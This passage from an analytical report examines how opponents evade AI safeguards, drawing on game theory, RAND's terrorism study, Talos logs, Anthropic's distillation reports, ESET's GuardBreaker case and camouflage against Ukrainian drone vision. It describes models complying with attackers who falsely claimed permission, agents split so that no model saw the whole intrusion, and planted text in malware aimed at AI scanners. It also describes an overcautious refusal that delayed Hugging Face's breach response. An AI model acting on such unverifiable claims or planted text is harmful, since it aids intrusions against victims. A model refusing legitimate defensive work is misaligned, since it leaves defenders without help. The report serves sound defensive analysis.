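The 92% figure can hold even if the attempts are not independent. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses similar arithmetic for a defender who searches for weaknesses. Its proof requires only that the chance of success in each round stay above some minimum, whatever happened earlier. By the same reasoning, an opponent whose chance never falls below 5% has at least a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

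Majumdar and Chavan's model has N possible attacks, and in each round the defender has at least a probability ε of finding each unrepaired one. If every repair works and lasts, the probability that any attack remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each per round, the defender has at least a 95% chance of having repaired them all after 199 rounds. Repetition can therefore help either side, but a defender who keeps the safeguard fixed leaves this advantage to the opponent.

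### Random checks

An owner can also make it harder for opponents to know what to prepare for. Imagine a service that can run only one of two checks on each request. Its opponent has two evasions, and each gets past a different check but fails against the other. If the service always uses the same check and the opponent knows which, the right evasion always works. If the service picks a check at random for each request, with equal odds, either evasion works only half the time.

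The opponent can know the odds, as long as the result of each draw stays secret. Equal odds are best here. If the service used the first check 70% of the time, the opponent would prepare for that check and succeed 70% of the time. More generally, if the service uses the first check with probability p, the opponent can succeed with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. That probability is lowest when p is one half.

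von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that a leader who can commit to a random mix does at least as well as in a game where both sides move at once. Revealing an actual decision can be more costly. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares a defender who discloses whether a model has a defence with one who doesn't, and suggests that disclosure could make the model less secure.

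An attacker who discovers even part of a predictable audit pattern might be able to avoid the audits. Security agencies already use game theory to randomize their schedules. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, cite patrols at Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals and the Coast Guard as examples. They propose the same approach for checking AI training data and deciding where to test models.

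Random checks work less well when failure has few consequences for the opponent. Someone who gets through half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. An attacker caught at an airport is unlikely to get four more tries, but a chatbot user might. Choosing checks at random is a way to ration them. If the service in the example could run both checks on every request, neither evasion would work.

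### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people treat it as a target. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) connects the law to people who change their attributes to get a better result from a classifier. The law can apply even without an enemy. For example, border guards judged by how many searches they do may search whichever lorries are quickest to unload. In the adversarial version, which *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) takes from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, someone deliberately undermines the measure and keeps adapting to it.

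Classifiers are vulnerable because they can't observe harm or intent directly. They rely on signs that accompanied harm in the training data, such as certain words in a request or a certain type of lorry. Those signs were reliable while nobody had a reason to avoid them. Once a classifier starts blocking people because of a sign, opponents have a strong reason to remove the sign while still causing the harm.

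The value of a sign therefore depends partly on how hard it is to fake. Milli and colleagues give the example of ranking pages on a social network. The number of likes may predict which pages are good, but it is easy to inflate, so a ranking that people will try to game should give likes little weight. A less accurate sign may be more useful if it is harder to fake.

Opponents may also return to old tactics. Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds between a spam filter and a spammer who could only add words. The spammer added innocent words, which the next filter learned to associate with spam. When the spammer stopped using them, the following filter treated them as innocent again, so the spammer brought them back. The defender's results kept alternating between two levels. Each filter learned only from the latest round, so a defender who kept the older examples might have avoided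 the cycle.

Li cites this work to support the claim that such contests have no fixed equilibrium, meaning that at least one side can always gain by changing its approach. But Dalvi and colleagues left the general question open. They proved that an equilibrium always exists in one simple version of the game, where each disguise is either impossible or takes the same effort as any other.

### What a powerful new move is worth

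So far, the moves available to each side have not changed. *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (Lohn, 2026) studies what happens when one side gains a new one. In this version of the children's game, only one player can use Dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. If both players play optimally, Dynamite raises that player's chance of winning from 50% to only 55.6%, counting a draw as half a win.

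The opponent limits its losses by playing scissors four times in nine instead of three. The owner responds by playing rock four times in nine, and plays Dynamite only three times in nine, no more often than any move in the original game. Dynamite helps the owner mainly because the threat of it makes the opponent play more scissors, which rock beats.

In games with more moves, the value of a new move falls roughly with the square of the number of opposing moves it can't beat. But a weaker new move can be worth more than a stronger one. In one seven-move game, Lohn gives one player a new move, Dynamite, that beats three moves, and gives the other a version that beats only two. The player with the weaker version comes out ahead if it beats the right two, including one that threatens that player.

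The model suggests that a new AI classifier could be valuable even if it rarely blocks anything. Opponents may avoid it by switching to methods that older safeguards catch, so an owner who counted only the classifier's own blocks would underestimate its value. An owner who dropped those older safeguards would lose much of the benefit, which fits Kuo's warning about armies that cut old capabilities to pay for new ones. But some old moves do become useless. When Lohn adds Dynamite for both players to a five-move game, best play no longer includes two of the original moves.

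A 55.6% chance of winning can be a large advantage over thousands of rounds, and Lohn doesn't claim that new technologies always have little value. The model, like other theories that are based on success over many rounds, is a poor guide when an opponent needs to succeed only once.

### What the models leave out

All these games start with a known list of moves, but real opponents invent new ones. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof concerns statements about the length of the shortest program that could produce a given prompt. A classifier might recognise a prompt as harmful without being able to prove such a statement, so the conclusion about guardrails doesn't clearly follow.

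*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that if danger depends on what a program does, no algorithm can block all the dangerous programs an AI agent might run without also blocking some safe ones. A guardrail that blocks everything would miss nothing, but it would be useless. A finite blocklist can't cover every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many. These results rule out a perfect guardrail but don't show how many errors its owner should expect.

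Updating a safeguard changes this problem but doesn't remove it. Majumdar and Chavan consider a service in which longer conversations and new tools keep making more attacks possible. Under their assumptions, the defender eventually covers each attack, although others may be open at any given time. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) similarly recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair to make a system as hard to break as possible, but does not claim that this guarantees safety.

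Learning also takes time and money. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that attackers know a classifier perfectly, and study how they could learn enough to evade it. They found efficient methods for doing this against simple linear classifiers, which add up weighted features much as the spam filter did. An attacker's initial ignorance may not protect the owners of those classifiers for long.

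Majumdar and Chavan include the cost of searching in a second model. The attacker gives up when

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds and fixes a weakness before an attack, and μ is the rate of repair after one. The attacker gains v per unit of time that a weakness stays usable and finds weaknesses at a rate of r per unit of effort, and each unit of effort costs c. In the paper's illustrative example, v is 4 and everything else is 1, and the attacker succeeds half the time. If the defender doubles both m and μ, attacking is no longer worthwhile. But a state that badly wants a weapon has a very high v, and a hobbyist who enjoys jailbreaking may hardly mind the effort, so either could be much harder to deter.

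Most of the models also include only one opponent. *Reflections and Fragments* points out that a fully coordinated group can count as one, but many people who misuse AI services have never met. They can still share published methods, and together they make many attempts. If 100 strangers each make one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. A defender who examines each account's history separately would find only one attempt per account.

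## How do opponents get around the safeguards of AI services?

Opponents were getting around protective technology long before AI services existed. One of the most careful records of how they did it is *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), a study of terrorism by Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND. It examines Palestinian armed groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, and the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and Britain. All of them faced searches, surveillance or fortified targets. Jackson's team sorted the groups' responses into four kinds: changing their practices, switching to different tools, avoiding the defence by operating elsewhere, and attacking the defence.

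The scheme applies fairly well to AI services because it classifies what the opponent changes, regardless of the technology. One response can belong to two of the four kinds. When the IRA began using mortars, for example, it adopted a new weapon and also avoided the walls around police stations by firing over them.

### How the IRA responded

The IRA used all four. Because police could match a bullet to a gun, it began keeping its guns in shared stores, delivering them just before an attack and taking them away immediately afterwards, so that a match no longer led to a person.

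The British army also learned to jam the radio signals that set off bombs. The IRA switched to other triggers, including older ones that jamming didn't affect, and used snipers more. When barriers closed off the centre of Belfast, the IRA sometimes left its bombs just outside them or chose less protected places. It also attacked the defences directly, and in 1992 it badly damaged Northern Ireland's forensic science laboratory with a very large bomb.

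These responses created difficulties for the IRA. Larger bombs damaged the homes of people whose support it wanted. At one point its bombs stopped going off, and its members couldn't determine why, so they had to find a solution by trial and error. Brendan Hughes, a senior member, recalled that British technology effectively brought the organisation to a standstill. The IRA got around most of the defences RAND could document, but those defences still slowed it down, so a long list of evasions is poor evidence that a safeguard was useless.

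### Changed practices: claiming permission

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Cisco's security research group Talos released in August 2026, gives the closest view of how criminals talk to AI models. AI coding assistants keep logs of what their users type, and Talos collected logs that attackers had exposed online by mistake. It also collected instruction files and the software the attackers had built.

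The people in these logs mostly did without the expert work that government testers have needed to build their hardest jailbreaks. They claimed to own the target, or to be taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. The model often then did what they asked. Talos found no elaborate disguises or encoded text, and it saw the same weakness across several models and platforms.

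One operator wanted to email tens of millions of old addresses to learn which still worked. The model objected that most of these people had never signed up for the site named in the emails, and that the plan came close to phishing. When the operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of the site, the model dropped its objection and also offered an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers. Talos checked the site's history and found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that it had harvested people's address books.

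Another operator wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic and presented the work as a test of home defences. The model built the basic tool. When later messages suggested that the operator already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, the model began to refuse further help and kept refusing through repeated arguments. The operator already had the tool, but the refusals still had some value because this person understood little of the code and needed the model to fix it.

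All four groups in RAND's study used operatives who didn't match the security forces' picture of a terrorist. Claiming permission to a chatbot works in much the same way, but it takes far less effort because the user only has to type a sentence that the model can't check, rather than find a suitable recruit.

Some users who say they are doing authorised security work are telling the truth. Talos found a researcher who appeared to be working within a real bug bounty programme, with a written list of permitted targets. The model helped the researcher catalogue more than 40 findings, which was presumably what its developer wanted. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos said that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Anthropic's block on penetration testing in Fable 5 also stops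 these honest users.

Some opponents divide an attack so that no AI agent has the whole objective. Cisco Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that split an intrusion among more than a dozen agents in this way. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model refused. As with the IRA's gun stores, no single piece of evidence reveals the whole operation, so a monitor has to detect it rather than any one agent.

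### What the logs can't establish

Talos calls its collection "significant" but doesn't give the number of logs or users, so its finding that "most" attackers persuaded the models can't be converted into a success rate. The safeguards in the logs worked inconsistently. In a Portuguese-speaking security tester's 64 sessions, the model refused to run one attack against a live website without written authorisation and declined to build a form for stealing login details. In other sessions, a brief claim to own the site was enough to get the model to comply.

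Not every case shows a safeguard being tested. One French-speaking operator used AI to build a system for stealing passwords and other credentials. Its target list held 9,180 internet hosts, and the operator's files contained data from 54 of them. Talos recovered no conversations from this case, so nobody can tell whether the model refused any requests. In another case, an attacker secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker also used AI, but the recovered conversations don't connect the AI to the mining software.

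Getting help from a model didn't guarantee success either. The Portuguese-speaking tester used an AI-built tool to try around 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. A Chinese-speaking operator gained access to recordings from live cameras but failed to take over a server, despite the model's repeated attempts. Talos found that experienced attackers gained far more from AI than novices, who often couldn't repair or improve what the model gave them. A count of bypassed refusals would therefore be a poor measure of the damage each attacker could do.

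In the logs, safeguards that depended on the user's honesty often failed against dishonest users, who got past them with almost no effort. The logs contain much less evidence about classifiers that block a type of request whatever the user claims, so they support a narrower conclusion than Biasini's advice to companies, "Don't trust model guardrails."

### Substitution: using a less guarded model

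When a model refuses, an opponent can try another. In the clearest example from the Talos material, a Spanish-speaking operator was looking for flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram and often handle cryptocurrency. The first model refused. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, the operator switched to an "uncensored" model, one without the usual refusals, which did the work quickly. The operator then let an AI agent probe a list of applications on its own. In at least one case, the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

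The first model's safeguard withheld help, but this only delayed the crime, and Talos doesn't report for how long. In general, a refusal on one service protects potential victims only to the extent that the opponent's next-best tool is worse, slower or more expensive. Anthropic applied a similar test to the Fable 5 bypass.

Cisco Talos mentions only one operator who abandoned a guarded model in this way, so the logs aren't enough to tell how common such moves are. Talos may mention only one partly because people who start with an uncensored model on their own computer never meet a refusal and have no guarded model to abandon. Talos points out that AI providers' safeguards are absent in that case.

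Attackers may also have had little reason to switch models. According to Axios, the hackers in the logs were using mostly closed models, which their developers run and can monitor. Attackers who can get good work out of a leading model by falsely claiming permission have little reason to use a weaker one. Providers that tighten their safeguards should therefore expect more attackers to switch, just as the IRA made more use of snipers after the army learned to jam its bombs. Tightening would still be useful, because some attackers would have to accept poorer tools.

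An opponent with more resources can build a substitute for the service through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is legal and common, and AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that a model built from another company's outputs without permission is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because the copier chooses which answers to train on, but Anthropic gives no test results to support it.

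Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train systems for defence work. Published papers are good evidence that researchers tried this, but weaker evidence that the military now relies on the resulting systems.

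*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a later Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

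That reuse also limits the provider, which can close an account but can't take back the answers already collected through it. Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the copier still needs advanced computing power.

### Avoidance: fake accounts and resellers

Distilling a hosted model requires access to it. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026 the company reported that three Chinese laboratories had got around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

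| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | What Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods across accounts |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Hundreds of fraudulent accounts of several types |
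| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools | A rapid move to a newly released Claude model |

The traffic averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account. Actual use was probably far less even, but the average suggests why a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaigns, since a busy programmer could easily generate as much. Anthropic says that a single prompt from a campaign might look harmless, and that the evidence was tens of thousands of variations on it coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

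The laboratories bought much of this access from commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

RAND found that simple evasions spread easily between armed groups, because one group can write them down for another, while those that need special equipment or skill spread slowly. Resellers weaken that distinction, because a laboratory that doesn't know how to run thousands of false accounts can pay somebody who does. The reseller also has a business reason to keep finding ways to run them after each round of bans.

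Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax was reacting to a better product, and Anthropic doesn't claim that MiniMax defeated a new safeguard in that time. But the speed shows that the campaign's organisers were watching the service closely and could redirect millions of requests quickly. A safeguard that covered only the older model would have missed nearly half the campaign's traffic within a day.

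Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published information about distillation by Chinese firms and had treated it as a breach of their terms of service. According to Google Cloud, someone can now copy a model's abilities through the same paid connection as any customer, without breaking into the company as earlier thieves of trade secrets did. The campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" as well as jailbreaks, according to a White House memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

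Criminals avoid account checks on a smaller scale. Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos logs seemed to be using AI accounts they had taken from businesses. This saves them money and makes their activity appear to come from a legitimate customer. If the provider bans the account, it punishes the business the account was taken from.

### The dispute over distillation

After US officials threatened sanctions in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations, saying they lacked any evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also cited the very short gap between American and Chinese model releases as a sign of China's own ability, but fast copying could also produce a short gap.

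The dispute escalated in September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation. The US claims that the practice lowers Chinese firms' research costs and strengthens China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Daily Maverick's *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Its commerce ministry replied that distillation was a neutral technique used by developers around the world, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

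The Chinese officials are right that distillation is standard practice, as Anthropic also says, but this is not a response to the narrower complaint about false accounts and forbidden resale. AsiaOne reports that at private talks between the two governments in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

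The public evidence for the narrower complaint comes mainly from the companies. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of laboratory staff. It also says industry partners confirmed part of this. Its figures are detailed enough to take seriously, but outsiders can't check its records. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

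The American case is weaker on how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose new restrictions. Even if determined firms got past an access rule with 24,000 false accounts, it would remain unclear how good their models would have been without Claude.

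### Attack: turning refusals against defenders

Few users of a hosted AI service can damage its safeguards directly, because they run on the provider's computers. But companies also use AI models to inspect suspicious files, and the attacker supplies those files. The attacker can so try to use the model's safeguards against the people it is supposed to help.

*GuardBreaker*, published by the Slovak security company ESET in September 2026, describes an attempt to stop AI scanners from examining malicious code. A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 was attacking a target in Ukraine with a small program that would download more malicious software. In a comment, which the computer ignores, the group had placed a decoy request for dangerous help that AI models normally refuse. The decoy was meant to make a scanner refuse to continue before it examined the harmful code below.

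ESET calls this an attempt, and there is no publicly known case in which it worked. The comment suggests that the group expected to encounter an AI scanner, and its other recent attacks also checked for ordinary analysis tools. Adding the text took almost no effort and didn't interfere with the program, so it was reasonable to include even if the group had little hope that it would work.

GuardBreaker is unusual because it is designed to cause a false positive, while most opponents look for false negatives. UAC-0099 wanted a safeguard against weapons advice to block the harmless task of inspecting a file, so that a different defence would miss something harmful.

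The IRA exploited defenders' caution in a similar way. At one time Belfast had three bomb disposal teams, and the IRA could overwhelm them by combining a few real bombs with many hoaxes, because the teams had to treat every hoax as possibly real. The IRA also used false calls for help to lure police into ambushes, until the police began phoning callers back before responding. That made officers safer but presumably delayed help for honest callers.

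A decoy like GuardBreaker's can succeed if the security system treats an inspection cut short by a refusal as a clean result. If the system instead sends such files to a person or another scanner, the decoy draws attention to the malicious file. Ordinary programs rarely contain requests for weapons advice, so the comment could become a warning sign once defenders know to look for it.

Other attackers have tried to influence AI scanners without provoking a refusal. ESET lists malicious software packages that contain false instructions to report the package as safe, and one that used a huge amount of filler to exhaust the model's capacity before it reached the harmful part. Malware called Skynet, an earlier example from June 2025, also contained planted text, but ReliaQuest judged in *Artificial intelligence tactics behind latest cyber threats* that the text did not yet work against updated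 models. Attackers have been interested in this approach for over a year, but these examples provide little evidence of damage.

Defenders can also run into refusals that nobody planned. During a breach in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, the company's main cloud-based model refused to analyse evidence of the intrusion. According to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, this delayed the response. Evidence from a break-in naturally contains attack code, which a classifier for dangerous requests is meant to detect.

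Talos calls such delays a "safety penalty" and argues that they favour attackers, who can use models without restrictions. The Hugging Face case supports this complaint, but we can't tell from one incident how often the problem occurs. Talos has also criticised models for helping attackers too readily. Both criticisms can be fair, since the same model can make both kinds of error. Opponents can easily test whether a model wrongly refuses defenders, and could exploit it if it does.

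### Opponents who leave no record

This record includes only people who made a mistake, attracted attention or published their work. The attackers in the Talos logs left files exposed. Anthropic can describe only the distillation campaigns it noticed, and ESET found a comment that its author had left in plain text. RAND's researchers had the same problem when studying terrorism, and they declined to count how often groups used each kind of response because they considered the extent of their missing data "unknowable".

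Even a large collection of cases would have this problem. Suppose 100 opponents use a crude method that defenders detect half the time, and another 100 use a careful method that defenders detect 5% of the time. The record will contain about 50 crude cases and five careful ones. A reader would conclude that the crude method was ten times as common, although equal numbers used each. If the careful opponents also did more harm, the record would omit most of the more harmful opponents.

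The methods in the Talos logs are simple, perhaps partly because people who leave their logs on the open internet may be less likely to use sophisticated techniques. But skilled attackers also appear in the logs, and they too had little need for elaborate methods. An opponent who can get past the safeguards by falsely claiming permission has no reason to spend weeks on a jailbreak.

The gaps can also make safeguards look worse than they are. Someone who asks for help with a crime, receives a refusal and gives up leaves no victim and no stolen data for a security company to find. Talos mostly sees the people who carried on. The AI provider has a record of the refusal but can't easily tell whether the person gave up, moved to another model or returned under a different name.

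Each kind of response also leaves evidence in a different place. A false claim of permission appears in the provider's logs, though it may look like an honest one. Fake accounts leave payment and network records that a provider can compare. Text aimed at a scanner is in the malicious file itself, so any security company that obtains the file can study it. When an opponent switches to an open-weight model on a private computer, the original provider sees at most an inactive account. The published record therefore probably understates substitution more than the other responses.

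## How do armies fool machine recognition on the battlefield?

To fool machine recognition, an army has to disguise trucks, launchers and soldiers, which are large, warm and often moving, whereas a hacker can disguise a request to a chatbot by rewording it. In 2026 Russian forces in Ukraine tried white paint, mannequins and dummy weapons. Photographs and videos document these tricks well, but there is much less evidence that any of them fooled a machine.

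### How a drone recognises a truck

A vision model learns from images that people have labelled "truck", "tank" or "bus". Training adjusts the model until its own labels mostly match theirs. Chapple discussed this with Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, in *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. According to the summary in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), the model learns to associate shapes, textures, markings and colours with each class. Russian military vehicles often share the same camouflage and markings, so the model learns these as part of the pattern.

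In flight, the model typically gives each object in the camera's view a class and a score. If the score for "military truck" passes a threshold, the software marks the object as a possible target. Ukraine has used the Hornet, an American-made attack drone, since the spring of 2026. An operator can confirm or change the Hornet's target before it attacks, and one operator can supervise several drones. Some experts think the Hornet may be able to find and strike targets on its own. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, says a human authorises every strike.

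The recogniser helps choose targets and also acts as a safeguard, because a drone should not attack anything it labels a school bus or a wreck. Chapple also quotes De Cubber on telling military buses from school buses, which matters on roads soldiers share with civilians. Here a false negative is a military truck that the software misses, and a false positive is a civilian vehicle or a dummy that it marks as a target.

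### Striped trucks

Russia had few other ways to protect its supply trucks. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, but it does not stop a drone that can home in on a truck by itself, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones now have Russian convoys riding out with four gun trucks* (2026). Ukrainian drones had also destroyed more than 400 Russian radars and anti-aircraft missile systems between June 2025 and March 2026.

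In late May 2026, photographs began to show Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks covered in white stripes or leaf-like swirls, including their wheels and tyres. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compares the markings to the "dazzle" patterns that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine officer at a periscope to judge a ship's range and course.

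A vision model may not recognize a striped truck that a person would identify at once, because it may have relied on dark green paint and an unbroken outline, which were reliable signs in its training images. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint pushes the vehicles outside the model's training distribution. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys' UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, uses the term "brittleness" for this dependence on very specific features, which the paint hides.

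Russia had tried something similar in August 2023, when it began laying old tyres across the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models have trouble identifying a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings. Her statement is the closest evidence in this record to an observed effect on a machine, but she offered it as a general illustration during a talk about AI and data, and gave no results from Ukrainian weapons.

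The effect of the trucks' stripes is only inferred, because nobody has published a comparison of how often the same drones detect painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads. Humphreys and De Cubber reason from how vision models work, and Newdick says the paint's effectiveness remains to be seen. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) quotes the Russian military channel Military Informant as saying that the stripes were meant to stop AI drones from identifying targets but were unlikely to affect their current algorithms.

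Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, dismisses the paint. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* quotes him as promising to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". According to ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026), a Slovak television report, he thinks the precision of the attack matters, not the target's appearance. A commander has good reason to say this in public whether or not it is true. His claim is also about destroying trucks that somebody has already found, and the stripes could still reduce the number that the software finds.

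Humphreys' laboratory noted in July that remote human operators were still flying the drones. Stripes may do more harm than good while a person is watching the video, because they make a truck far more conspicuous. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see it, even through a camera. Russia may have been preparing for drones that search for targets without human help, or it may have overestimated how much of the searching drones already did.

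### Retraining and its data

Humphreys expects any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life". According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern, starting the cycle again. Brave1 says that Russia is continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers are adapting to it.

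Newdick mentions two sources for the images, simulated training environments and data from real missions. Simulation can quickly produce thousands of images of striped trucks, though these may not look much like a real truck seen through dust by a cheap camera. Mission footage is more realistic, but somebody has to confirm what each object was so that it can be labeled correctly.

An army can confirm some recognition errors more easily than others. When a drone attacks an inflatable tank, the target collapses instead of burning, and the footage may show the mistake. Software that fails to notice a striped truck keeps no record of the miss, so an analyst has to find the truck in old footage or learn about it from another source. A force that relies on its own strike videos should therefore learn about decoys faster than about camouflage.

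Newdick suggests that developers could also retrain drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Dalvi and colleagues' retrained spam filter similarly used the spammers' added words against them. But the advantage would disappear if Russia painted the same pattern on wrecks, because the drones would then attack those as well.

Changing the pattern each time may also favour the side painting the trucks. Moore warned that programmers could spend a lot of time on computer vision and gain little before the next pattern appeared. Newdick thinks it unclear how hard endless new patterns would be to overcome. Programmers could train the model on trucks in many random colours and patterns, so that it relies more on shape. That would take more work at first, but it might help the model recognise trucks in designs that Russia hasn't used yet.

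### Dummies and decoys

Armies use decoys to cause false positives, whereas paint is meant to cause false negatives. In early November 2026, footage showed mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied Ukraine, imitating mobile fire teams, the small groups of soldiers who shoot at drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that the analysts who published the footage said this was "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets automatically.

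Even the mannequins' purpose is inferred here, and Militarnyi doesn't report that a drone attacked one. Ukrainian drone operators had been striking real fire teams since at least May, so dummies would make sense even if the drones used no AI. They might also make a road look better defended than it was.

About a month later, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a decoy launcher meant to fool people. According to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (December 2026), Russian troops put a dummy Kozerog launcher in plain view near real, well-hidden weapons. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators look for the source and may find the dummy first. In another case, troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing, while the working tank sat in a better-hidden shelter nearby.

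The brigade's spokesperson did not mention a machine recogniser in either case, so neither case shows an effect on a machine. The public learned of both tricks because the brigade detected them. Software that marks the most likely target in view and then stops searching could have the same weakness as a hurried operator, but neither case tests this.

There is better evidence that deception works on people. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a fake radio call that Maurin made from a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025. Maurin pretended to be in a trench that Russian troops might have captured, and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner leaving a bunker to check the trench. The Russians had been listening, and their reaction revealed that they held the position.

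Maurin wants armies to aim such tricks at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". The article discloses that Maurin founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the proposal.

Ukraine also uses decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar signature of real equipment, according to *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine*. The paper cites Russia's claim to have destroyed more American HIMARS rocket launchers than Ukraine had received. Decoys could account for some of the claimed losses, but so could propaganda, and the total doesn't show whether a person or a machine chose the targets.

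### What fifty decoys cost

A decoy can be worthwhile even if the enemy suspects it is one. Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones made of foam or wood into its attacks on Ukraine. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which strengthens its radar reflection so that it resembles an armed Shahed drone. Maurin cites media reports that half of the drones in these attacks were decoys, and puts their price below $10,000. A Western anti-aircraft missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars, but Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500.

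Suppose Russia sends fifty decoys at $10,000 each, for a total of $500,000. The table uses Maurin's prices, including $500,000 per missile, and assumes the defender fires one shot at each decoy.

| Defender's weapon | Price per shot | Cost of fifty shots | Defender's cost per dollar of decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | $500,000 | $25 million | $50 |
| Sting interceptor | $2,500 | $125,000 | $0.25 |

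The defender spends fifty times as much as the attacker if it fires one missile at each decoy, but only a quarter as much as the attacker if it fires one Sting. It could therefore fire four Stings at each decoy for the same amount the attacker spent. Firing two missiles at each decoy would double the missile bill to $50 million. These figures also leave out limited stocks, and a country can run out of missiles long before it runs out of money.

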